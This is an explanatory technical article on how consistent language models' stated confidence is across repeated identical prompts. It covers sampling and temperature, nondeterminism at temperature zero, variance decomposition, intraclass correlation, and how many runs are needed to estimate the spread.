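# Run-to-run consistency of verbalised confidence in small and large language models

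## What is verbalised confidence, and what counts as asking again?

Verbalised confidence is the number or phrase a language model writes when asked how likely its answer is to be correct, or how likely an event is to happen. Researchers and software developers use it as an easy way to judge whether to trust an output. However, the number can change between identical requests. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) uses the example question "Who directed *Fight Club*?" Suppose a user asks one model this question five times, each time in a new conversation, and requests a percentage along with the name. In this invented example, the model answers "David Fincher" every time, but its stated confidence is 90%, 75%, 95%, 80% and 70%.

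### How a model writes a number

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. It estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software then selects one token by what Keeling and Street describe as a weighted lottery, with these probabilities as the weights. This selection is called sampling. The software adds the token to the text, feeds the longer text back into the model and repeats the process, which can produce a whole page. After the question about *Fight Club*, the lottery may select "David" and, on the next round, "Fincher".

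Temperature is the setting that controls how far the lottery departs from the most probable token. The network gives each token a raw score z, the logit, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where T is the temperature. At T = 1 the model's own probabilities apply. Suppose, with invented figures again, that a model about to write its confidence gives 50% to the token "90", 30% to "80" and 20% to "70". At a temperature of 0.5 the same scores yield about 66%, 24% and 11%, so "90" wins more often. At a temperature of 2 they yield about 42%, 32% and 26%, and the three numbers come up almost equally often. As the temperature approaches zero the software picks "90" every time, at least in theory.

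Users of commercial models cannot always set the temperature. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to models from many companies, notes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature and that any value a user sends has no effect. OpenAI's documentation page *Create chat completion* says that support for such settings differs between models, particularly among newer reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, says that reasoning models generally allow no sampling settings at all. An experimenter may therefore be unable to turn off random sampling.

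A model samples the digits of a stated confidence in the same way as it samples the director's name. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) says that the answer to a question about confidence "is more text", and that a model learns from its training data how people express confidence, which differs from how often they are right. The numbers resemble human habits of speech. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023), a comparison of four models on five datasets, every model wrote its confidence in multiples of five, mostly between 80% and 100%. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* reports that Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, used only eight distinct confidence values.

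*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) measured the probability a model gave to each number from 0% to 100%, rather than having it write one percentage. The percentage a user sees is a single random draw from a distribution of this kind. In reasoning models, the score comes after both the working and the final answer, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes. The distribution of scores therefore depends on text that has itself been sampled.

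### Three measures of confidence

A verbalised confidence is the confidence a model states when asked for it. In the *Fight Club* case, Keeling and Street imagine the prompt "How confident are you that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" and the reply "75%", which is the verbalised confidence. Whether it reports a credence, meaning a degree of belief that the model actually holds, is a separate question. The wording of the request varies a good deal between studies. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), which presents a test of short factual questions, asks for "your best guess, along with your confidence as a percentage". In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 commercial models and asked for a whole number from 0 to 100, explaining in the prompt that 50 meant a coin flip and 25 a random guess among four options. The prompt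 in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten phrases, each with a range, from "No chance" (0.0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0).

Token-probability confidence is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, not from what it writes about its own confidence. Keeling and Street's version gives the model the statement that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, adds "True or False?", and takes the probability of the token "True" as the confidence. Another version multiplies the probabilities of the answer's own tokens. If "David" has a probability of 0.90 and "Fincher" has a probability of 0.98 after "David", the full name has a probability of 0.90 × 0.98, or about 0.88. Long answers score low on this measure just because more probabilities are multiplied. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero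 and von der Wense, 2026) describes a common correction, which takes the nth root of the product for an answer of n tokens. If "David" and "Fincher" are the only two tokens, the corrected confidence is about 0.94.

Answer consistency is how often repeated runs give the same answer, whatever confidence the model states. Keeling and Street explain that if the model names Fincher in 95 of 100 independent trials, one can infer a confidence of around 95%. If it names Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, the inferred confidence in Fincher is around 40%. OpenAI measured answer consistency on SimpleQA by asking its models each question 100 times, and compared how often an answer appeared with how often it was right.

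Repetition therefore plays a different role in each measure. Answer consistency can only be measured by asking the question more than once. Token-probability confidence involves no random sampling when the prompt and answer are fixed, because the software reads the probabilities directly. Verbalised confidence produces a number on every run, but a reader cannot tell from one number how different the next might be.

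The measures also disagree in practice. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) audited several models and found that average verbalised confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than average token-probability confidence on the same items. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) applied several measures to the same stored responses from open models, with ten responses per prompt, on seven sets of mostly scientific questions. Verbalised confidence was unrelated to accuracy in the models trained to follow instructions, though some reasoning models did slightly better. Only answer consistency tracked accuracy well, but Müller and colleagues acknowledge that a model that makes the same mistake in all ten responses still gets a perfect consistency score.

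An answer can also change while the stated confidence stays high. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) describes a case from earlier work in which models return "Answer A" at 100% confidence and then "Answer B" at 95% on a second sample of the same question. If only one answer is correct, the two figures cannot both be right. But they differ by only five points, so a researcher who recorded only the confidence would call the model steady.

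As the example shows, when a model rates its confidence in its own answer, the answer can change from run to run, and the confidence is then about a different proposition. A model that writes "Fincher, 90%" and then "Tarantino, 60%" has rated two different claims. If the prompt instead asks for the probability that it will rain in Geneva tomorrow, every run concerns the same proposition, and any difference between the numbers is a difference in judgment. The same is true of the prompt "How confident are you that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", because it names the answer in advance. Studies of repeated confidence use both questions that fix the proposition and questions that let it vary, so their figures are not directly comparable.

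### Calibration and steadiness

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be right, and the same should hold at every other confidence level. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so a single answer cannot show whether a model is calibrated.

Confidence that is stable across repeated runs is not necessarily well calibrated. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, when asked simply for a percentage, write a figure near the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. This rate was measured across many questions, not repeated runs of one question. But a model that nearly always writes a number close to 100 has little room to vary, so its numbers will look stable while carrying almost no information. Even well-calibrated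 confidence can be uninformative. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model that gives 70% confidence to every answer, and is right 70% of the time, is perfectly calibrated.

Calibration does not guarantee steadiness either. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions, all correctly, and 100 hard ones, half of them correctly. On each easy question it states 90% confidence in four runs out of five and 60% in the other. On each hard question it states 60% in four runs out of five and 90% in the other. In a typical run through all 200 questions, it gives 90% to 80 easy answers, all correct, and 20 hard ones, ten of them correct, for a total of 90 correct out of 100. It gives 60% to the remaining 20 easy answers and 80 hard ones, of which 60 out of 100 are correct. The model is perfectly calibrated, yet its stated confidence on any one question can change by 30 points between runs.

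ConfidenceBench put all 200 questions to each model three times at temperature 1.0 and computed the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bands by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. Claude Sonnet 4 had an error of 0.169, with a standard deviation of 0.003 over the three passes. GPT-5 Nano was better calibrated, with an error of 0.083, but its score was less stable, with a standard deviation of 0.023. These standard deviations describe a score for the whole test, so they can miss changes on single questions, because a rise in stated confidence on one question can cancel a fall on another.

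### Runs, rewordings and follow-ups

Here, a run is one submission of the same prompt to the same model, with the same settings and no memory of earlier submissions. The five *Fight Club* requests were runs because each began a new conversation with the same words.

A user who changes "How confident are you?" to "How likely is it that you are right?" has given the model a different input, and any change in the stated confidence may come from the wording. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tests robustness to such changes by altering the prompts. Responses to a reworded prompt are also subject to the randomness that makes responses to an identical prompt vary, so the variation measured across wordings includes the variation from repetition alone.

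A follow-up in the same conversation ("Are you sure?") changes the input even when the question is repeated word for word, because the model now also processes the earlier exchange. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) tracks confidence on a scale from 0 to 5 while a conversation partner tries to persuade the model to change its answer. It finds that when the model does change its answer, its stated confidence declines over the preceding rounds. That decline is a response to what the partner wrote. Smaller changes in the conversation also affect confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that models state or imply more confidence in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own than when the user supplies the same answer.

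Researchers can deliberately include an earlier answer in the prompt, as the ten-phrase prompt described above does. Each time they submit that whole prompt counts as a run. The answer is fixed, so only the confidence can vary between runs.

Pelucchi and Valdenegro-Toro (2023) reported an early observation of run-to-run change in *ChatGPT Prompting Cannot Estimate Predictive Uncertainty in High-Resource Languages*. They pasted sentences or questions by hand into the ChatGPT website (24 May 2023 version) in blocks of 15, asking for an answer and a percentage confidence for each. When they sent the same block more than once, both the answers and the confidences changed. For each task and language, they sent a subset of 75 items three more times in new chats. Over the four rounds, the average confidence had a standard deviation of 0.8 to 3.3 percentage points, depending on the task and language.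 They concluded that ChatGPT's answers and confidence "vary only slightly".

That conclusion holds for the averages but may well overstate the consistency of single items. If the 75 confidences had varied independently, a standard deviation of 2 points in their average would imply a standard deviation of about 17 points for a typical item, because averaging divides independent variation by the square root of 75. ChatGPT wrote the numbers in lists of 15, so they probably moved together to some extent, which would make the true figure for single items lower, but we can't tell how much lower from the published averages.

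### One number as a decision rule

Verbalised confidence is appealing largely because it needs only one run. ffrench-Constant and colleagues recommend it partly for this reason and partly because it works on closed commercial models. They say a system with a reliable confidence figure can pass a difficult question to a stronger model, decline to answer, or call in a human reviewer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that users and automated agents see only the text a model produces, not the probabilities behind it, and that agents increasingly act on this text without supervision. Developers give users and agents little help in judging the text. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families and found no calibration results.

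A rule of this kind needs a threshold, so a small difference in stated confidence can reverse the decision. Suppose a company accepts any answer with a stated confidence of 80% or more and sends the rest to staff for review. Of the five invented *Fight Club* runs, three would be accepted and two sent for review, although the model gave the same correct answer to the same question each time.

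## Why does an identical prompt produce different numbers?

Two runs of one prompt can give different answers, reach the same answer through different reasoning, or match in both and still end with different numbers. An early difference affects everything the model writes after it. In the *Fight Club* example, a switch from "Fincher" to "Tarantino" changes which claim the model is rating. If both runs produce "Fincher" but the reasoning in one also considers Sofia Coppola, that run may end with a lower number. Even if the two runs agree word for word up to the last line, their numbers can differ because the software samples the number too.

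*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to write four separate parts in order: its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1.

### The distribution over confidence tokens

Once the answer and the reasoning are on the page, the number is one draw from the model's distribution over possible confidences. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, define this distribution as part of a method for training models to state better-calibrated confidence. Their prompt asks for an answer followed by "Confidence:" and a percentage, and they take the tokens 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 100 as the possible confidences. If f_i is the logit of the token for i%, the probability of writing that token is

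q_i = exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j),

where the sum runs over all 101 numbers. This is the earlier softmax formula at a temperature of 1, applied to the number tokens alone. The definition assumes that each number is a single token. For a model that writes 85 as "8" and then "5", a researcher has to multiply two probabilities to get the same thing.

The distribution shows how much variation remains when nothing else changes. In the invented example from the previous section, the model gave 50% probability to "90", 30% to "80" and 20% to "70", which gives a mean of 83 and a standard deviation of 7.8 points. Changing the temperature has little effect here. The standard deviation is 6.8 points at a temperature of 0.5 and 8.1 at 2, because all the plausible numbers lie between 70 and 90, and no distribution within that range can have a standard deviation above 10.

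Li and colleagues designed their training to concentrate this distribution. For an answer that is right (y = 1) or wrong (y = 0), the model's penalty is

ℓ(q, y) = Σ_i q_i (y − i/100)²,

which they call the tokenized Brier score. They prove that the expected penalty is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the one number closest to its true chance of being right. The reason is fairly simple. If the answer has a probability η of being correct, then writing i% costs η(1 − η) + (η − i/100)² on average. The expected penalty for the whole distribution is a weighted average of these costs, and a weighted average is lowest when all the weight is on the smallest item. A model with a 67% chance of being right should therefore write 67 every time, and any spread around 67 adds to its penalty.

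A perfectly trained model would thus have no variation left in this last step. Whether real training comes close is less clear. Li and colleagues trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and calibration improved a lot in some of them. For Llama-3.1-8B, the expected calibration error on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several texts, fell from 0.48 to 0.04. But they had the trained models always write the most probable token, so these results don't show how much the numbers would vary under random sampling.

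### Variation within and between answers

When the answer can change as well, the total variation has two sources, and the law of total variance separates them. If C is the stated confidence and A is the answer,

Var(C) = E[Var(C | A)] + Var(E[C | A]).

The within-answer variance, E[Var(C | A)], is the average variance in confidence among runs that give the same answer. The between-answer variance, Var(E[C | A]), measures how far apart the average confidences for different answers are. Both weight each answer by how often it occurs.

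Suppose that a model gives answer A in 60% of runs, with a mean confidence of 90 and a standard deviation of 5. In the other 40% it gives answer B, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. The calculation then goes as follows:

- The within-answer variance is 0.6 × 5² + 0.4 × 10² = 15 + 40 = 55.
- The overall mean is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78.
- The between-answer variance is 0.6 × (90 − 78)² + 0.4 × (60 − 78)² = 86.4 + 129.6 = 216.
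- The total variance is 55 + 216 = 271, so the standard deviation is about 16.5.

Switching between answers accounts for about 80% of the variance here. A researcher would report a standard deviation of 5 from the runs with answer A alone, but 16.5 from all the runs. The numbers that Pelucchi and Valdenegro-Toro collected from ChatGPT also mix the two sources of variance, because the answers changed between runs as well.

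With only two answers, the between-answer variance is p(1 − p)d², where p is the share of runs that give one of them and d is the gap between their mean confidences. If d is small, this variance can be very small even when the answer changes often. In the case described earlier, where a model was 100% confident in one answer and 95% confident in another, giving each answer in half of the runs would contribute a standard deviation of only 2.5 percentage points.

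A large between-answer variance is not always a fault, either, because it can increase when a model becomes more coherent. If A and B can't both be right, their probabilities should add up to no more than 100%, but the model in the worked example gives them 90% and 60%. If it gave A 90% and B 10% instead, it would be more coherent, but its stated confidence would vary more from run to run. The between-answer variance would rise from 216 to 1,536, and the total standard deviation from 16.5 to about 40.

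Damani and colleagues tested models for this kind of coherence. They sampled several responses to each question, averaged the confidence stated for each distinct answer, and added up the averages. Their own model's totals clustered around 1 on HotpotQA, which resembled its training data. On other datasets its totals exceeded 1, but by less than those of a model trained only to answer correctly.

The same law can separate the reasoning from the final draw. If R is the reasoning, the within-answer variance becomes

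E[Var(C | A)] = E[Var(C | A, R)] + E[Var(E[C | A, R] | A)].

The term with Var(C | A, R) is the variation in the number when the answer and the reasoning stay the same. The remaining term is the variation that different chains of reasoning add. If sampling the number itself accounted for 20 of the 55 in the example, differences in reasoning would account for the other 35.

### Repeating the analysis and repeating the whole solution

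Damani and colleagues came close to measuring these components in a real model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses and a reward makes the better ones more likely. Ordinary training of this kind gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Their method, RLCR, also subtracts the squared difference between the stated confidence and that 1 or 0. A correct answer with a confidence of 0.9 gets 0.99, a wrong answer with the same confidence gets −0.81, and a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.1 gets −0.01.

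The training data consisted of 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions included both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third included only one, and the rest included neither. Low stated confidence was therefore justified on some questions and high confidence on others.

One study compared the variability of confidence under two ways of repeating a question. The first method fixed the question, the solution and the final answer, and sampled 16 analyses, each ending in a confidence. The second fixed only the question and sampled 16 complete responses, whose reasoning and answers could differ. Variability was measured for each question as the standard deviation of the 16 confidences under each method.

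The confidences varied noticeably more when the model generated a new solution each time. Fixing the solution narrowed the distribution of standard deviations but didn't bring it close to zero, and Damani and colleagues call the remaining spread "non-trivial". They plotted the two distributions but gave no average for either, so the size of the difference in points is unknown. They also don't name the dataset or the sampling temperature used here. A companion analysis repeats only the fixed-answer part on seven datasets (HotpotQA, TriviaQA, SimpleQA, MATH-500, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and GPQA), where most standard deviations were low.

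The comparison suggests that much of the variation arises before the model begins to rate its answer. It doesn't show how much comes from changes in the answer and how much from changes in the reasoning, because both could vary in the complete responses. Separating the two would require comparing responses that reached the same answer through different reasoning. Similarly, the 16 analyses of a fixed solution differed in wording as well as in the final number, so their spread is not the same as the spread of the confidence tokens alone, and is probably larger.

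The result may not hold for models with ordinary training. The RLCR model used the whole range of confidence from 0 to 1, with many values between 0.4 and 0.8. The comparison model, which the same team trained for correctness alone, gave almost all its answers a confidence between 0.9 and 1. Such near-constant confidence would leave little room for variation under either method. These results also come from a model of one size, so we can't tell from them whether a larger one would vary less.

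*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) tested how reasoning affects the confidence of Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a model trained to predict real events. The model answered each forecasting question ten times after reasoning freely and ten times with an empty reasoning section inserted, which forced an immediate answer. The study then compared the average confidence in the two conditions.

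The averages were nearly identical. Across questions, their rank correlation was 0.90 on the main test set and 0.87 and 0.78 on two sets of newer questions from Al Jazeera's coverage. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that confidence doesn't depend on reasoning. That seems right for a question's average confidence, but averaging ten runs removes most of the run-to-run variation. If one chain of reasoning raised the number by ten points and another lowered it by ten, the average would not change. Their result is therefore compatible with the larger spread that Damani and colleagues found.

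### Raising the temperature

Temperature affects every sampled token, so a higher setting should increase the variation at all of these steps. Sarfati and colleagues tested the effect on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a smaller model from the same family. They gave it 296 questions about news events, most with summaries of relevant articles, and asked for a short answer and the probability that it was correct. They ran each question ten times at each of ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0, for 29,600 responses in all. Another language model judged which answers meant the same thing.

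| Measure | Temperature 0.2 | Temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer consistency (share of runs giving the most common answer) | 65.9% | 30.1% |
| Distinct answers per question, on average | 1.86 | 3.50 |
| Mean stated confidence | about 50% | about 50% |
| Accuracy | about 37% | 32.8% |

Answer consistency fell steadily as temperature rose across the whole range. Accuracy stayed within about a point of 37% up to a temperature of about 1.6, and mean confidence stayed near 50%. Above that temperature the model began to produce malformed responses, and at 2.0 the researchers could extract an answer from only 92% of responses. Sarfati and colleagues describe the model as "stable but overconfident".

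The stability applies to the average over all questions. A model that states 50% on every run and a model that alternates between 20% and 80% both have a mean of 50%, but their standard deviations are 0 and 30 points. The experiment also averages 2,960 responses at each temperature, so even if confidence on a single question had a standard deviation of 30 points, random variation would move the average by only about half a point. The mean would look flat unless temperature pushed confidence in one direction.

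The distribution of stated confidences also hardly changed between temperatures of 0.4 and 1.6, with about 22% of responses stating confidence above 90%. This is stronger evidence than an unchanged mean, because it rules out a general drift towards the middle or the extremes. It doesn't show whether the same questions received the high numbers each time.

In the same paper, Sarfati and colleagues took variation on single questions seriously. When they removed news articles from the prompt to see how the forecast changed, they averaged the stated probability over three responses per prompt and tried to distinguish the effect of the removal from ordinary sampling variation. The within-question standard deviation at each temperature could be calculated directly from the ten responses per question in the temperature experiment, but not from answer consistency, accuracy and mean confidence.

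*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) examined consistency on single items. Models were given statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and asked which of four confidence levels, from low to very high, the scientists had attached to each. In repeated runs at a temperature of 1, the results for each statement were "largely consistent". The paper gives no figure for this, and a four-level scale hides small changes. The models were also predicting the scientists' confidence, not rating their own answers. Later experiments in the paper used a temperature of 0 where possible, to make them reproducible.

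### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same output

At temperature 0, the software normally uses greedy decoding, which takes the token with the highest logit at every step instead of drawing one at random. This would produce the same text every time if the logits were exactly the same on every run, but they can differ very slightly because of how computers do arithmetic.

A computer stores most fractions with limited precision and rounds the result of each operation, so the order of the operations can change a sum. With ordinary floating-point numbers, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The differences inside a language model are far smaller, but each logit results from a very large number of additions.

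Rounding doesn't explain why the order of operations would change between runs. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result each time. This is evidence against the common assumption that results vary because graphics processors, which carry out thousands of operations at once, finish them in an unpredictable order.

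A server handles several requests together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how many users are active at that moment. In a passage that Willison quotes on his blog, the lab says this varying load is the main reason nearly all hosted models give inconsistent output, including those that run on other kinds of processor. *The Token Not Taken*, a 2026 paper on randomness in AI agents, explains that when the batch size changes, the software may add the same numbers in a different order. The paper uses the term "batch-invariant" for a system that avoids this, so that the output for one request is the same whatever other requests share its batch.

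Tiny differences in the logits usually have no effect, because the same token still scores highest. They can change the choice when the two highest scores are almost equal, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. If "80" and "90" are nearly tied as the next token, a difference in the last digits of the calculation can change the stated confidence from one to the other. A near-tie earlier in the response can have a larger effect, because one changed word in the reasoning alters the text on which the answer and the confidence depend.

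*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) shows that batching can change the output of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. With greedy decoding, the output for one fixed prompt changed from the 58th token onward when the prompt ran in a batch of eight identical prompts instead of alone. In batches of 32 and 128, and in a mixed batch of 128 different prompts, the output matched the single-request run. The test used only one prompt, so it doesn't show how often such changes happen.

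*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum that summarises the Thinking Machines article of the same name, reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different texts with standard software and a single text with batch-invariant software. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) examines thousands of responses from OpenAI's models with a fixed random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random draws. The differences were sparse and concentrated at a few positions in the text.

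Hardware can also affect a model's output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares greedy decoding under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. Accuracy varied between combinations, more so in reasoning models than in others. The variation almost vanished with 32-bit arithmetic, which is more precise than the 16-bit formats in the comparison. Users of commercial models can't see which machine handles a request, so two apparently identical runs may use different hardware.

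Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, repeated two sets of questions about compass directions on six models. Setting the temperature to 0 and fixing the seed, where the model allowed one, reduced the variation in most cases, but no combination of settings made the answers identical for every model and both sets. The one model they ran on their own computer, a small version of Llama 3, gave the same results each time once they fixed the seed. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score on the shorter set over 90 repetitions was 0.833 through Microsoft's service and 0.840 through OpenAI's, a small but statistically significant difference.

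These experiments measured text, answers and scores rather than stated confidence, so they show that confidence can change at temperature 0 but not by how many points. Researchers who run a model on their own machines can avoid the problem, but the model runs more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a batch-invariant mode in the model-serving program SGLang. The mode also accepts a seed for each request, so a researcher can repeat a run exactly even at temperatures above 0.

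A model can write the same number on every run even when it gives other numbers substantial probability. In the invented distribution above, greedy decoding writes "90" every time, although that token has a probability of only 50% and the mean of the distribution is 83. A model that gave "90" a probability of 99% would produce the same output, so both models would have a within-question standard deviation of zero at temperature 0. Researchers could tell them apart only by sampling or by reading the token probabilities directly.

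## How is the spread measured, and how many runs are enough?

The basic measure is the within-question standard deviation, which is the standard deviation of the confidences a model states over repeated runs of one question. If the model states c_1, c_2, …, c_R over R runs, and c̄ is their average, then

s = √[ Σ_r (c_r − c̄)² / (R − 1) ].

The formula divides by R − 1 instead of R because the average comes from the same runs and so lies a little closer to them than the true mean does.

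Suppose a model states confidence levels of 70, 90, 60, 95 and 80 in five runs of one question. The average is 79, and the runs differ from it by −9, 11, −19, 16 and 1. The squares of these differences add up to 820, so the variance is 820/4 = 205 and the standard deviation is 14.3 points. On a second question, the same model states 85, 90, 90, 85 and 90. The average is 88 and the standard deviation is 2.7 points.

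*Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) converts this kind of standard deviation, s, into a repeatability coefficient, 1.96 × √2 × s. About 95% of pairs of runs should differ by less than this amount. The √2 appears because the difference between two independent runs has twice the variance of a single run. The coefficient is about 40 points for the first invented question and 8 points for the second.

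### Pooling over questions

To describe a model over Q questions with equal numbers of runs, a researcher averages the variances and then takes the square root:

s_pooled = √( Σ_q s_q² / Q ).

For the two invented questions this gives √[(205 + 7.5)/2], or 10.3 points. Averaging the two standard deviations directly gives 8.5. The direct average is also biased low when there are few runs, because the standard deviation of three normally distributed numbers is on average about 11% below the true value, while the variance is unbiased.

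A pooled figure can still mislead if a few questions produce most of the variation. In *Explain Your Code* (2026), a language model graded the transcripts of 50 oral examinations five times each. The pooled standard deviation was 1.7 points, but the median gap between the highest and lowest of the five scores was only 1 point. If scores had varied equally across all the examinations, that gap would typically have been about 4 points. So most examinations received nearly the same score each time, while a minority received scores that varied much more.

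The measured spread also depends on the questions. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) reports the average within-question standard deviation when models rate their own answers repeatedly. For Claude, it was 0.021 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, and about six times as high, 0.127, on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A comparison between two models therefore needs to use the same questions for both.

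### Intraclass and test-retest correlation

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, compares run-to-run variation with the differences between questions. If σ_b² is the variance of the questions' true averages and σ_w² is the variance between runs of one question, then

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²).

An ICC of 1 means all the variance lies between questions, so every run of a question gives the same number. An ICC of 0 means the questions' averages differ no more than they would by chance. With R runs per question, the estimated ICC is (M_b − M_w) / (M_b + (R − 1)M_w), where M_w is the pooled within-question variance and M_b is R times the variance of the questions' averages.

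The two invented questions have averages of 79 and 88, so M_b is 202.5, M_w is 106.25 and the ICC is about 0.15. Adding a third question, on which the model states 5, 5, 10, 5 and 10, raises the ICC to 0.96. The model's stated confidence on the first question still ranges from 60 to 95, but the ICC rises because the third question makes the differences between questions much larger.

The ICC can also be low when the stated confidence barely varies. Some small models give almost the same confidence whatever the question. If the questions' averages have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and repeated runs of the same question have a standard deviation of 1 point, the ICC is 0.25/1.25 = 0.20, although no user would notice the variation. If the model writes 95 every time on every question, both variances are zero and the ICC is undefined.

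The test-retest correlation is the ordinary correlation, across many questions, between the confidences from one run and those from another. It is usually close to the ICC, because two runs of a question share only that question's average confidence. The two measures differ when all the confidences shift together between runs. For example, if every confidence is exactly five points higher on the second run, the test-retest correlation is still 1, but the ICC falls.

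Psychologists use these correlations because they limit what a measurement can predict. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of a questionnaire with a test-retest correlation of 0.40. Its correlation with the outcome it should predict can't exceed √0.40, or about 0.63, even if that outcome is measured without error. By the same argument, if a model's confidence varies a lot between runs, its confidence from a single run can only be a weak guide to which answers are right, even if the average over many runs is informative.

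Individual numbers can change between runs even when the correlation between runs is high. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) had AI models mark each of 291 items from handwritten examinations five times. The most consistent of the main models had an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.874, but its marks repeated exactly on only 49.8% of the items.

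### A high intraclass correlation in practice

One of the largest tests with identical prompts measured optimism rather than confidence in an answer, though on the same scale from 0 to 100. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to play the chief financial officer of a particular company on a particular date and rate its optimism about the US economy. They matched each request to one of 6,075 answers that real executives gave to a survey between 2002 and 2025, and sent each request three times.

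About 96% of the variance lay between survey observations and the rest between calls (ICC 0.958). Correlations between pairs of calls ranged from 0.957 to 0.959, and the average within-prompt standard deviation was 2.22 points. For their main analysis, Graham and colleagues used the mean of the three calls. The Spearman–Brown formula, n × ICC / (1 + (n − 1) × ICC), gives a reliability of about 0.985 for this mean, with n = 3.

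The figure of 2.22 probably understates how much the model varied, because it is an average of standard deviations from three calls each. The three-call means had a standard deviation of 16.2 points across observations. Combined with an ICC of 0.958, this implies a pooled within-prompt standard deviation of about 3.4. Small-sample bias explains only part of the gap between 2.22 and 3.4, so confidence must have varied much more on some prompts than on others.

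The prompts also contributed to the high ICC. Most contained the executive's earlier ratings and the model's earlier forecasts for the same person, along with an instruction to treat that history as a strong guide. This made the model's ratings differ more between people. Within one quarter, the model's ratings were 90% as spread out as those of the real executives when the prompt included this history, but only about 25% as spread out when it didn't. If calls for first-time respondents also varied by 3.4 points, a rough calculation puts the ICC within a quarter below 0.6.

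### How precisely five runs fix the spread

A standard deviation from a handful of runs is itself very uncertain. If the confidences follow a normal distribution, (R − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with R − 1 degrees of freedom, where σ is the true standard deviation. This gives a 95% confidence interval for σ as a multiple of the estimate:

| Runs of one question | Lower limit | Upper limit |
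|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 × s | 6.28 × s |
| 5 | 0.60 × s | 2.87 × s |
| 10 | 0.69 × s | 1.83 × s |
| 20 | 0.76 × s | 1.46 × s |
| 50 | 0.84 × s | 1.25 × s |
| 100 | 0.88 × s | 1.16 × s |

For the first invented question, the estimate of 14.3 points is therefore compatible with a true standard deviation of about 9 to 41 points. For the second, the range is about 1.6 to 7.9. Five runs are enough to tell these two questions apart only because their spreads differ so much. With five runs each, one standard deviation has to be at least about 3.1 times the other for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

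Pooling many questions improves precision quickly. Three runs on each of 100 questions provide 200 degrees of freedom, and the interval for a common standard deviation narrows to between 0.91 and 1.11 times the estimate. But this calculation assumes that every question has the same true standard deviation, which is rarely plausible. The bootstrap is safer. The researcher draws questions at random with replacement, keeps all the runs of each question together, recalculates the pooled figure and repeats this many times.

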